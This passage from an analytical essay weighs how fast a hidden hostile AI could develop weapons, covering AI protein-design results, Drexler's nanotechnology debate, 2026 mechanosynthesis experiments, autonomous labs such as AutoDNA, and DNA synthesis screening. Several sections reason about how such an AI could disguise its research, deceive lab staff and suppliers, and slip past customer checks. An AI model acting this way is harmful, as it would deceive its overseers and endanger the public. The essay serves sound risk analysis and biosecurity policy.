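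In Shanehsazzadeh's own study, which Anthropic published in August, two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 16 targets in sessions of 24 to 48 hours. People chose the targets, wrote a 16,000-word prompt explaining how to run such a project, paid for the computing and ordered the proteins, but made none of the design decisions. Two outside laboratories got clear results for 15 of the targets and found that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, a hit rate of 27 percent. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15 percent. Among the designs that Claude had ranked first, 49 percent bound, so its rankings had some predictive value.

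OpenAI took a different approach in November. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), 35 of 322 small binders (10.9 percent) attached to their targets. Specialised models supplied the sequences and helped to choose which designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 percent, though for a somewhat different set of targets.

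The GPT-6 models did much better at improving something that already worked than at creating something new, a pattern also seen in GPT-5's recipes. They redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 percent) bound.

The hit rate also determines how much testing remains. If each design has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a hit rate of one in a thousand, a designer would need to test about 3,000 designs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At OpenAI's rate the number falls to 26, and at Claude's to 10. Testing so few designs takes much less material and work. But a big enough laboratory could test all 3,000 in one batch, so the better hit rate might not reduce the number of rounds of testing.

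Claude's hit rate also varied by target, from 0 to 90 percent. On one target it reached 80 percent, compared with 38.3 percent in a design competition run by Adaptyv Bio, one of the two testing laboratories. On another, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, the laboratories confirmed none of its 90 designs. If each design had independently had a 27 percent chance of success, the odds of 90 failures would have been less than one in a trillion. The failures must have had a common cause, so making more designs of the same kind would probably not have helped.

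It is also hard to predict which models will fail on which targets. Claude Opus 4.8 designed working binders for an immune protein on which several expert groups had failed, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic does not know why. OpenAI's results also varied by target. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), reports that of the 35 designs that bound their intended targets, 18 were for one target and only one was for another.

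Binding is only an early step towards a useful protein. oaoage lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety among the properties that OpenAI would still have to test. If a design had to meet five independent requirements and had a 27 percent chance of meeting each, only about one design in 700 would meet all five. With a 90 percent chance of meeting each, 59 percent of designs would.

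To skip testing altogether, an AI would have to be right nearly every time about every property that mattered. The best published success rates for single properties are getting fairly high. Biohub, a research organisation with its own protein model, reports 36 to 88 percent for small binders, depending on the target, but only 15 to 29 percent for designs based on antibodies.

### A pattern without a known function

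In September Anthropic announced a different kind of result, from AI agents that searched existing data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the find to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme. One agent spotted the repeats "by eye", according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). When Anthropic updated its announcement on 7 October, it still described the system's function as unknown.

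Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. People also dispute who found it first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen team, which had been sharing its research with Claude, says the finding matched its own work. Anthropic denies that its researchers learned from those conversations.

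Whoever found it first, the search took less than a day. Anthropic has built a laboratory where people test ideas from such searches. In this case, calculation produced a good question, which biologists will have to answer by experiment.

The history of CRISPR offers some support to both sides. Japanese researchers first noticed the repeats in 1987. In 2005 three groups compared DNA sequences on computers and found that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, which suggested that bacteria used them for defence. An experiment confirmed this in 2007. Biologists therefore took 18 years to reach the right idea and two to test it. They spent part of the 18 years collecting the sequences they needed to compare, but a better thinker could probably have reached the idea sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that scientific progress is often delayed until someone has the right idea,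 but biologists still needed an experiment to confirm that bacteria used these sequences for defence.

### Where the time goes

The Ginkgo study makes it possible to estimate how much time better thinking would save. If each round has to finish before the next can start, then

total time = number of rounds × (thinking time + physical time).

Smith and colleagues report six rounds in six months, or about 30 days a round. They do not report how long GPT-5 and the staff spent analysing results and planning, so the figures below are based on an assumed five days of this work per round. That leaves 25 days for everything else, including preparing ingredients and waiting for machines. The changes in the table are also assumptions.

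| Change | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × (5 + 25) | 180 days |
| Thinking takes no time | 6 × (0 + 25) | 150 days |
| Half as many rounds | 3 × (5 + 25) | 90 days |
| Enough machines to run each round's tests in parallel, in two days | 6 × (5 + 2) | 42 days |
| All three changes | 3 × (0 + 2) | 6 days |

Under the assumptions in the table, instant thinking alone saves only a month, so even an AI that thought a million times faster than GPT-5 would have needed five months. The saving depends on how much of each round is assumed to go to thinking. If thinking had taken 15 days of each round, instant thinking would have halved the total time.

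Better thinking could save more time than faster thinking because it could reduce the number of rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this sort of gain, and the study gives some reason to take it seriously. OpenAI says that once GPT-5 had the earlier paper and the tools, it needed only three rounds and two months to set the new record. Those rounds benefited from the data and better materials of the first three, so we can't conclude that GPT-5 could have done the whole job in half the time.

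Running tests in parallel speeds up each round, but the rounds themselves are harder to run in parallel because each depends on the results of the one before. An AI could run the follow-up experiments for every possible result in advance, but the number of experiments grows quickly. If each round were a single experiment with ten possible outcomes, covering three rounds at once would take 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments instead of three. That might be practical for tiny mixtures on a tray, but much less so for experiments that are large, need scarce materials or are likely to attract attention.

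How much time faster thinking saves also depends on the speed of the laboratory. When each round needs 25 days of physical work, reducing thinking time to zero shortens the total by a sixth. When each round needs only two days of physical work, it shortens the total by more than two-thirds, from 42 days to 12. Faster laboratories would therefore make the same fast-thinking AI more dangerous.

None of this removes the wait for the reactions, which usually took 20 hours. At 20 hours each, six rounds would have taken at least five days, and three rounds at least two and a half. But 20 hours is less than 3 percent of a 30-day round. Most of the six months went on other things, and more machines or better planning could have shortened many of them. Smith and colleagues also ran some of the reactions for only six hours, using different equipment. So the minimum time set by the reactions was far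 shorter than the time the project took, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

But an AI in hiding would probably not have a laboratory as good as Ginkgo's, and it would have to buy or rent the extra machines without attracting attention. Many experiments are also slower than this one. Anthropic's models designed binders in a day or two, but Anthropic says laboratory testing of such designs still takes weeks. Biohub says developing a single binder candidate usually takes three to four years, before any trials in people. If each of six rounds required three months of observation, the project would take a year and a half even if the AI thought instantly.

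### Fewer rounds, or a floor

These results fit two expectations about how much testing AI systems will need as they improve. One is that they will need fewer rounds every year, until most of their designs work the first time. Binder designers have already gone from testing tens of thousands of designs to testing a few dozen, and general-purpose models now do work that used to need a team of specialists. The other is that the number of rounds will stop falling once AI has learned all it can from past experiments, because it will then have to wait for new ones, however intelligent it is.

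So far, there is much better evidence that calculation reduces the number of designs tested in each round than that it reduces the number of rounds. The studies of protein binders mostly report the results of one batch. They do not follow a design through all the later tests to a finished product, so they can't show whether the whole process is getting shorter.

It would strongly support the first expectation if a model designed proteins for unfamiliar targets and correctly predicted, before testing, how nearly all of the first batch would perform on every important property. A new medicine or material that needed two rounds of testing where similar ones had needed twenty would be even better evidence. But hit rates that stopped rising while the models kept improving would suggest a floor on how much testing is needed. So would complete failures that persisted on unfamiliar targets, or development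 times that stayed at several years after design time had shrunk to a few hours.

Even if calculation cannot replace every experiment, the remaining experiments might not delay an AI long enough to protect anyone. An AI could finish three rounds of one-day tests in less than a week. Ten rounds of three months each would take two and a half years, which would give other people far more time to notice. How much experiment is needed depends on the weapon, and experiments on glowing proteins provide little evidence about it.

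Medicine may also be a misleading guide to how long an attacker would need, because developers spend years showing that a drug is safe. An attacker would not need that evidence and might accept a design that only probably worked. But a failed attempt could expose the project, so an AI that wanted to stay hidden would have reason to seek more certainty. It could not get all of that certainty in a secret laboratory, because nobody can measure how a disease would spread through a whole population without releasing it. The AI would have to rely on its prediction.

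The 2026 results make it hard to argue that an AI would need as many experiments as human inventors did, at least in fields with plenty of data. But they are not evidence that an AI could do without experiments in fields where people have measured very little. Molecular nanotechnology is the extreme case, because nobody has a working self-copying machine to check a simulation against.

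## Nanotechnology and whether the feared machines can be built

Hacking would help an AI less with molecular nanotechnology than with biological or nuclear weapons. Plans for working bombs and centrifuges exist and can be stolen, but nobody has plans for a working machine that builds things atom by atom and copies itself. An AI would have to invent one, if such machines are possible at all, and how long that took would depend on how much of the work it could do by calculation.

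### Drexler's proposal

The idea comes mainly from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who called the machines "assemblers" in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). In *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his claim that assemblers "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". Chemists usually mix vast numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. An assembler would instead bring one reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it into place, a process researchers call mechanosynthesis.

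Building anything useful this way would take enormous speed or a vast number of machines. A single *E. coli* bacterium contains very roughly a hundred billion atoms, so a device that placed one atom a second would take more than 3,000 years to build something that size. Drexler expected his devices to work about a million times a second, which would cut the time to little more than a day. He also expected assemblers to build more assemblers. In his example, a machine that copied itself every thousand seconds would become more than 68 billion machines in ten hours.

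Drexler's more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used established physics to calculate how gears, bearings and conveyors made of a few thousand atoms might behave. Critics could check the calculations, but nobody could build the parts to test them.

### The argument with Smalley

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

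Smalley thought that a machine would need "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, and that so many fingers would not fit in a space a few atoms wide. He also thought the fingers would be sticky, so a machine that bonded an atom to a finger firmly enough to carry it might be unable to release it.

Drexler challenged Smalley to defend these objections. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the four letters that followed. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes do in living cells to speed up particular reactions and ribosomes do to build proteins. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded together, so a machine does not have to grip each one.

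Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but objected that they work only in water. He argued that living things cannot make a silicon crystal or steel, so a machine that relied on enzymes could not make most of what modern technology needs. A machine that worked without water, he said, would depend on chemistry that nobody had discovered.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said conveyors and mechanical arms would keep molecules apart until they were needed and then bring them together, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list", and accused Drexler of having "scared our children".

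Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that many work in other liquids, as Drexler pointed out in a response published in KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003). Smalley had also spent his first article criticizing a design that Drexler had not proposed. But Drexler had no experiments showing that there were many reliable reactions, and theory alone could not settle that.

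Congress asked a committee of the US National Academies to examine the question. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) acknowledged that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee pointed out that a calculation may show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental results.

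The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. So even if the theory behind a machine is sound, the machine may take half a century to build, or may never be built.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned about machines that copied themselves out of control. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, quotes his fear that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario became known as "grey goo", a name Drexler came to regret.

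By 2004 Drexler considered the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that a factory about as mobile as a desktop printer could make the same products more simply than a swarm of self-copying machines. He still thought runaway copying was physically possible, but saw no reason for anyone to do the difficult engineering it would require. He was more worried about what people would deliberately make with the factories, including weapons.

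This is reassuring about accidents but less so about a hostile AI, which might have the reason Drexler thought was missing. An AI might also find one of his desktop factories more useful than a swarm, because the factory could make many different things and would not have to survive outdoors.

Freitas looked at how fast a swarm could spread before people noticed. Converting living matter into machines gives off heat. He calculated that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take around 20 months to finish the conversion, and that faster ones would be noticed sooner. Noticing them would help only if people had some way to stop them.

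Another argument, from chemistry, is that a free-living machine would have no advantage over a bacterium. Its parts would be so small that they would stick together unless a liquid kept them moving. A vacuum inside the machine would leak whenever the machine took in material. Metal parts would corrode, and a machine made largely of a scarce element would soon run out of it. To grab and release molecules, the machine would need flexible parts, but these shake violently at ordinary temperatures and would spoil the aim of any rigid arm. An engineer who solved all these problems would end up building a bacterium, with water, enzymes and something like a ribosome.

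This is a good argument against machines that live in the open and eat whatever they find. It is much weaker against a factory with clean supplies, pumps and mains electricity, because the factory does not have to fit everything into a space the size of a cell. The argument also treats the obstacles mostly one at a time, and a design that changed several things together might avoid some of them.

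### "Diamondoid bacteria"

In Yudkowsky's 2022 takeover story, the self-copying machines are "diamondoid bacteria". In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a pseudonymous physicist who simulates materials at this scale, could not find the phrase in any scientific paper and traced it to a September 2021 Twitter post by Yudkowsky. Scientists had, however, researched building things out of diamond-like carbon, which is extremely strong and stiff.

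Freitas and another theorist, Ralph Merkle, started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s, hoping to have commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all of the project's publications were theoretical or computational, and only one experimental team ever joined. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had begun as a critic of the idea, led that team.

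Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months trying to work on diamond and got only a few blurry images. The microscope they needed scans a surface with a very sharp tip, which often gets damaged. Experimenters can usually repair the tip in place on silicon, but on diamond they have to move it to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon, where it did much better, and the collaboration faded away in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond. Years of calculations about the best tool for placing the atoms had not shown that experimenters would be unable to see the diamond surface clearly.

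Other laboratories had been moving single atoms since about 1990, when IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon, but they mostly slid the atoms across a surface. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble "even a rudimentary 3D structure", and that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off.

titotal guessed that at the existing pace of research, factories of Drexler's kind would take at least 60 years, if they ever arrived. Enthusiasts have a poor record on dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

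### Placing atoms since 2023

Part of titotal's account is already out of date. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has begun to do some of what the Nanofactory Collaboration only simulated, and Freitas and Merkle co-authored its main papers. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) reported the mechanical removal of single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface.

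Researchers next added atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and then joined further pairs to them. They succeeded in 327 of 351 attempts (93 percent), and their largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) removed silicon atoms, succeeding in all 163 attempts with their best tool.

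These results help settle part of the argument between Drexler and Smalley. Blue and colleagues got the outcome they wanted only about 40 to 60 percent of the time on a surface they had not specially prepared, which is roughly the trouble Smalley predicted. But preparing the surface or improving the tool largely fixed this, so sticky fingers are not the fundamental barrier he thought they were. His list of reliable reactions is still short, though it now has several entries.

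The success rates, though high for an experiment, are very low for a factory. Cowie and colleagues built one eight-carbon pattern in four steps, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. Together, these rates give about a 70 percent chance that all four steps work the first time. At 93 percent a step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is less than one in a thousand.

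A bacterial ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms, not counting hydrogen. A machine that placed them one at a time could make no more than about one error per 140,000 placements to have an even chance of building a perfect copy. It could have a higher error rate if it could find and correct its mistakes. Blue and colleagues made a small advance toward such correction by removing stray atoms that an earlier step had left behind.

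The patterns also have no moving parts and cannot build anything else. The carbon experiments took place at four degrees above absolute zero, and Blue and colleagues' paper alone has 58 authors. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article that traces the work to Freitas and Merkle's theories, acknowledges that the experiments do not amount to an assembler.

AI systems have started to take over some of the skilled work at the microscope. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee developed an AI that moves individual molecules. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) reports that it worked for more than 25 hours to make one structure with electronic properties chosen in advance. Moriarty had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck to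 the tip, so a machine that can work through the night would remove a bottleneck, though people would still have to build and maintain the microscope.

Other approaches are also advancing. Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) describes a way to move columns of atoms inside a solid instead of on its surface. In DNA origami, researchers design strands of DNA that fold themselves into chosen shapes. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that the field has progressed from fixed shapes to moving devices, but that problems with stability, scale and manufacturing still limit it.

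Chemists and living cells can make DNA devices and AI-designed proteins in huge numbers, which is a big practical advantage over the work on silicon. But these devices and proteins are soft, most need water, and they do not copy themselves, so they are closer to the machinery of a cell than to Drexler's factory.

### How far simulation could go

Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, but the amount of calculation makes it hard for an AI to simulate everything and skip the laboratory. A complete quantum description of *n* electrons depends on 3*n* coordinates at once. Recording it at just ten points per coordinate takes 10³ⁿ numbers, which is a thousand for one electron and 10³⁰ for ten. No computer could store 10³⁰ numbers, and even a small molecular machine would have many thousands of electrons.

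Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking each one. It is often accurate, but titotal, who uses such methods professionally, says high-quality simulations can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

Different approximations can also give different results. In one of the Nanofactory Collaboration's early simulations, the better of two tools failed to leave its carbon on the diamond surface four times out of five. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the same tool worked every time. titotal was sceptical of the second result, but nobody could do the experiment needed to check it.

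The 2026 work combined calculation and experiment. Blue and colleagues calculated that two competing bonds in their first tool were almost equally strong, so they could not confidently predict which would break. In the laboratory, the tool left its carbon behind 54 percent of the time. They reasoned from the calculated strengths that replacing one atom would make the tool much better at removing silicon, and this was the version that succeeded in all 163 attempts. The calculations probably saved them many failed designs, but they needed experiments to find out how well each tool worked.

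The essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* compares this with electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every component. Nanomachines have no such tested components. One commenter replies that an AI would need computationally intensive simulations only for the basic building blocks, and could then combine them as engineers combine transistors. That could save a lot of computing if the simulated blocks behaved like the real ones.

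Yudkowsky replied to the essay that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to call protein folding unsolvable, even for a superintelligence. He is right that sceptics underestimated what calculation could do, but AlphaFold 2 was trained on a huge store of laboratory measurements. The public record on mechanosynthesis consists of a few hundred attempts at a handful of reactions, nearly all on silicon. An AI would probably have to make many of the missing measurements itself.

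### Possible, or soon

Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest evidence that self-copying machines are possible is that living things such as algae already copy themselves. Yudkowsky has also argued that engineers could do better than evolution, because proteins hold their folded shape mostly through weak forces, while the carbon bonds in diamond are far stronger.

Algae prove that molecular machinery made of proteins can copy itself in water, but not that a dry machine made of diamond could do so. Stronger bonds would make a stronger structure, but not necessarily a better machine. An enzyme has to release what it makes, and cells rely on weak bonds partly because they are easy to undo. Diamond's strength is also one reason Moriarty's team found it so hard to work with. Still, engineers have outdone biology in other fields, so it would be surprising if biology had already reached the limit here.

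Neither half of the argument is evidence about how quickly such machines could be developed. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years or more to produce the first algae, but it had no plan, so we can't infer from its pace how long a competent designer would need.

A discussion below titotal's essay separates whether self-copying machines are possible from how quickly they could be built. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on "AI 2027", put the chance that a self-copying factory could exist in principle at about 80 percent if it had to be made of diamond-like material and 95 percent if it could be made of anything. titotal gave the diamond version no more than a 10 percent chance, but was more than 95 percent confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible.

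They disagreed much more about whether a million superintelligences could build one within a few years. Kokotajlo put the chance that some kind of very powerful factory would appear at about 50 percent, which he called a wild guess. titotal guessed that they could not. If the AIs relied on people in laboratories, the work would go at a human pace. To do without people, they would first need a specialised automated laboratory, which alone would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo accepted that the timing mattered, because AIs that needed ten years or longer would probably find a better way to take over.

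The experiments of 2025 and 2026 favour Kokotajlo a little. Human researchers achieved something that titotal had described as too hard, less than three years after the essay appeared, and AI is now speeding up the calculations and the work at the microscope. titotal's minimum of 60 years therefore looks too long. But going from 18 carbon atoms to a factory would also require moving parts, tools that make other tools, and a way to run enormous numbers of them at once, and nobody has achieved any of these by mechanosynthesis. There is still no evidence that anyone could build such a factory in days or months.

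An AI could hide the purpose of its nanotechnology research more easily than the research itself. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* argues that the data an AI needed would be too specific to nanomachines to collect through unrelated experiments. Very few laboratories could do the necessary experiments, so outsiders would know where to look. But Cowie and colleagues hope that atomic precision will lead to faster and more efficient electronics, and an AI could give the same honest-sounding reason for paying a laboratory to continue. Inspectors would then have to work out the purpose of research that looked exactly as they expected.

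An AI that wanted a weapon quickly would have little reason to pursue nanotechnology, because living things already copy themselves and thousands of ordinary laboratories can grow them.

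## Access to laboratories and biological supplies

An AI with money could try to get biological work done without owning a laboratory, by becoming a customer of the companies and universities that do experiments for other people. Some of them let customers control the machines over the internet. The AI would still depend on what the machines can do without human help, and on staff and suppliers, who may ask what the work is for.

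### How the laboratories work

A cloud laboratory lets a customer design and run experiments from a web browser (Ireland, 2022, *What are Cloud Labs?*). The customer describes each step in software, and robots measure out liquids, move samples between instruments and send back the results as data. In a laboratory that The Guardian visited in 2022, magnetic conveyor belts carried samples to robot arms, which loaded them into the machines. The customer never enters the building, but the operator's staff still take in deliveries, stock the shelves and repair whatever breaks.

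In an autonomous laboratory, an AI chooses the experiments in place of the customer, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory. The term "cloud" refers only to who can reach the machines, so a laboratory can be a cloud laboratory, an autonomous one, or both.

Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* sorts laboratories into levels by how much people still do. At the level it calls general lab automation, scientists plan the experiments, program the machines and fix the programs when they go wrong. At the next level, they still plan and analyse, but they can give their plan to an AI agent in ordinary language. This helps because, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot is "surprisingly slow". PNNL, an American government laboratory, has built an AI system that translates a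 scientist's goal into the robot's language. An AI that already writes good code would find programming the robot easier than most biologists do.

Physical problems in the laboratory are harder to fix with software. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists unnoticed failures, contamination, mixed-up samples and conditions that drift over time. Someone at the bench may see that something looks wrong, but an AI has only what the instruments record.

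Automated results can also be misread. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper reporting that the A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory, had made dozens of new materials in days. The researchers corrected the paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new. An AI working in secret would have no outsiders to point out such a mistake.

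### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, which Wu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, is one of the fullest demonstrations so far of AI-run laboratory work in biology. 江 (2026) explains in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that in most earlier systems, experts set up the instruments, fixed the procedure and wrote the rules for improving it. They then added AI to separate parts of the work, such as searching the literature. AutoDNA's designers instead built the laboratory around AI agents that handle the whole sequence, from reading papers to revising the plan after each result.

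A user of AutoDNA types a request in ordinary language. A planning agent divides the work among other agents, which search the literature, choose ingredients, design the procedure, write the code and run the hardware. The software describes each instrument as a few simple services, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipetting machine, so an agent can use it without knowing how its motors work. 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated more than 20 types of instrument.

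AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it on lab machines. The simulation tracks liquids, containers and instrument settings, and it once caught a program that would have taken a reading from an instrument with no sample in it. When several experiments need the same machine, the system can look for another that does the same job and rewrite the code to use it. This cut the time for running several procedures together to about a third.

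The agents also improved a method of making DNA until its yield matched the published results of human experts, and they identified a cancer mutation in a patient's sample. In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in 78 strands of DNA and then read it back correctly. This took 11,382 hardware operations over 203.5 hours, or about eight and a half days. People mainly cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them.

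But people had built and configured the laboratory and prepared the ingredients before the run began, as Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. They also dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments involved only nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), not cells or animals. Turner adds that the study does not show that a novice could do dangerous biological work with such a system, or measure how much it would help one.

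AutoDNA is therefore good evidence that AI agents can run a laboratory that experts have built for them, but much weaker evidence that an AI could acquire such a laboratory or do the same with living material. Copying the software to another site would not be enough to run a laboratory there. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who wrote a commentary on the study, noted that manufacturers give their instruments different programming interfaces. He warned that without a common standard, every autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project.

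### How many laboratories an AI could rent

A 2025 RAND survey found 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide. Most of them seem to be internal platforms that outside scientists and start-ups could not use. The writer and podcaster Rob Reid gave a higher figure on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*, saying that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud laboratories, and suggested that they were becoming a major source of biological risk.

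In early 2026 the main companies selling general cloud-laboratory services were Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. Ginkgo had just launched its service. Strateos ran two automated laboratories in California but was shifting towards installing its software at clients' sites. A few other companies, such as the protein-testing firm Adaptyv Bio, called themselves cloud laboratories but offered a narrower range of services.

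Price alone would not keep a well-funded AI out. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, which is far more than most amateurs could afford but a tiny fraction of the $1.5 billion that hackers stole from Bybit.

Getting started is a bigger obstacle. Each company has its own software for describing experiments, and a new procedure has to suit its instruments. The company's engineers usually work through this with the customer, and ask what the experiment is and what it is for. Tessa Alexanian, who wrote a guide to cloud laboratories for policymakers, says the first step is more like "establish a client relationship" than "open an account and make an order". The effort is worthwhile mainly for customers who want to run the same procedure many times or test a large number of molecules. Doing a one-off procedure by hand is often easier.

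These difficulties make cloud laboratories a poor route for a secret project at present, but most of them are not deliberate safeguards. They drive customers away, so the companies have good reason to remove them. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, told The Guardian that laboratories say they work only with trusted partners but are also keen to open up their market. If AI agents make experiments easy to set up, the conversation with an engineer may disappear unless the company keeps it as a check.

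In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview from July, Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says that AI models can now work with cloud laboratories "end to end, with no humans involved" to design and make potentially concerning products. Nevo adds that RAND's tests show the models are getting closer to being able to synthesise pathogens on their own.

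"No humans involved" presumably means that nobody directed the model, since a cloud laboratory still has staff to stock and maintain it. If so, Nevo's warning is compatible with the small number of laboratories, because the tests concern what a model can do once a laboratory has accepted its work. An AI that could do all the technical work would still have to get through the awkward conversations before acceptance, but a laboratory could no longer assume that a customer who managed that work was a trained scientist.

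Contract research organisations offer another way to buy laboratory work. Their employees do experiments for clients, mostly by hand, so the client needs neither robots nor special software. But these trained employees would see what they were asked to handle, so an AI would have to deceive them, as it would anyone else it hired for physical tasks.

### What suppliers check

A company that practises synthesis screening checks each DNA order against sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins before filling it. If the software finds a possible match, a specialist reviews it. Many matches come from vaccine developers and disease researchers with legitimate reasons to order such material, so the specialist may have to ask the customer to explain the order.

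The company also checks the customer. In a glossary for a survey of British users, the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT) and RAND Europe describe customer screening as verifying identity and legitimacy. In practice, this means checking that the buyer exists, belongs to a real organisation and has a believable use for the order.

This second check could be harder for an AI acting on its own to pass, because it has no passport, employer or scientific record. It would need a real person or organisation to act for it. But companies can't treat the use of AI as a warning sign in itself, because honest scientists now use AI agents to plan experiments and place orders. A supplier also needs to know that its instructions come from the approved customer, so good customer checks depend partly on computer security.

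Cloud laboratories can review the experiment as well as the materials. The operators told The Guardian that they examine planned experiments and can reject any that look illegal or dangerous. AutoDNA's simulation serves a different purpose. Turner explains that it can catch a program that would fail, but a harmful experiment might be programmed perfectly. Zou writes in the *Nature* commentary that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". Both want laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them, and Turner also recommends controls on access and records of who authorised the work.

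AutoDNA's creators accept that it would need more safeguards. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, objected that people who set up such a laboratory and leave it running "can't keep track of it". Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA study, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, with steps that require human approval and a way to pause experiments in progress.

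According to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*, published tests have found gaps in synthesis screening, and later fixes reduced the risk but did not remove it.

### What the law requires

American screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organisations started taking precautions. They describe the policies that followed as a series of reactions by government and industry. The government issued guidance for DNA makers in 2010. In 2024 it issued a framework under which scientists with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screened.

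President Trump ordered a revision of that framework in May 2025. Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan called for stricter screening requirements and a way for companies to share data, as CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports. But a condition on federal funding does not oblige a company to screen an order from a private customer who has no such funding.

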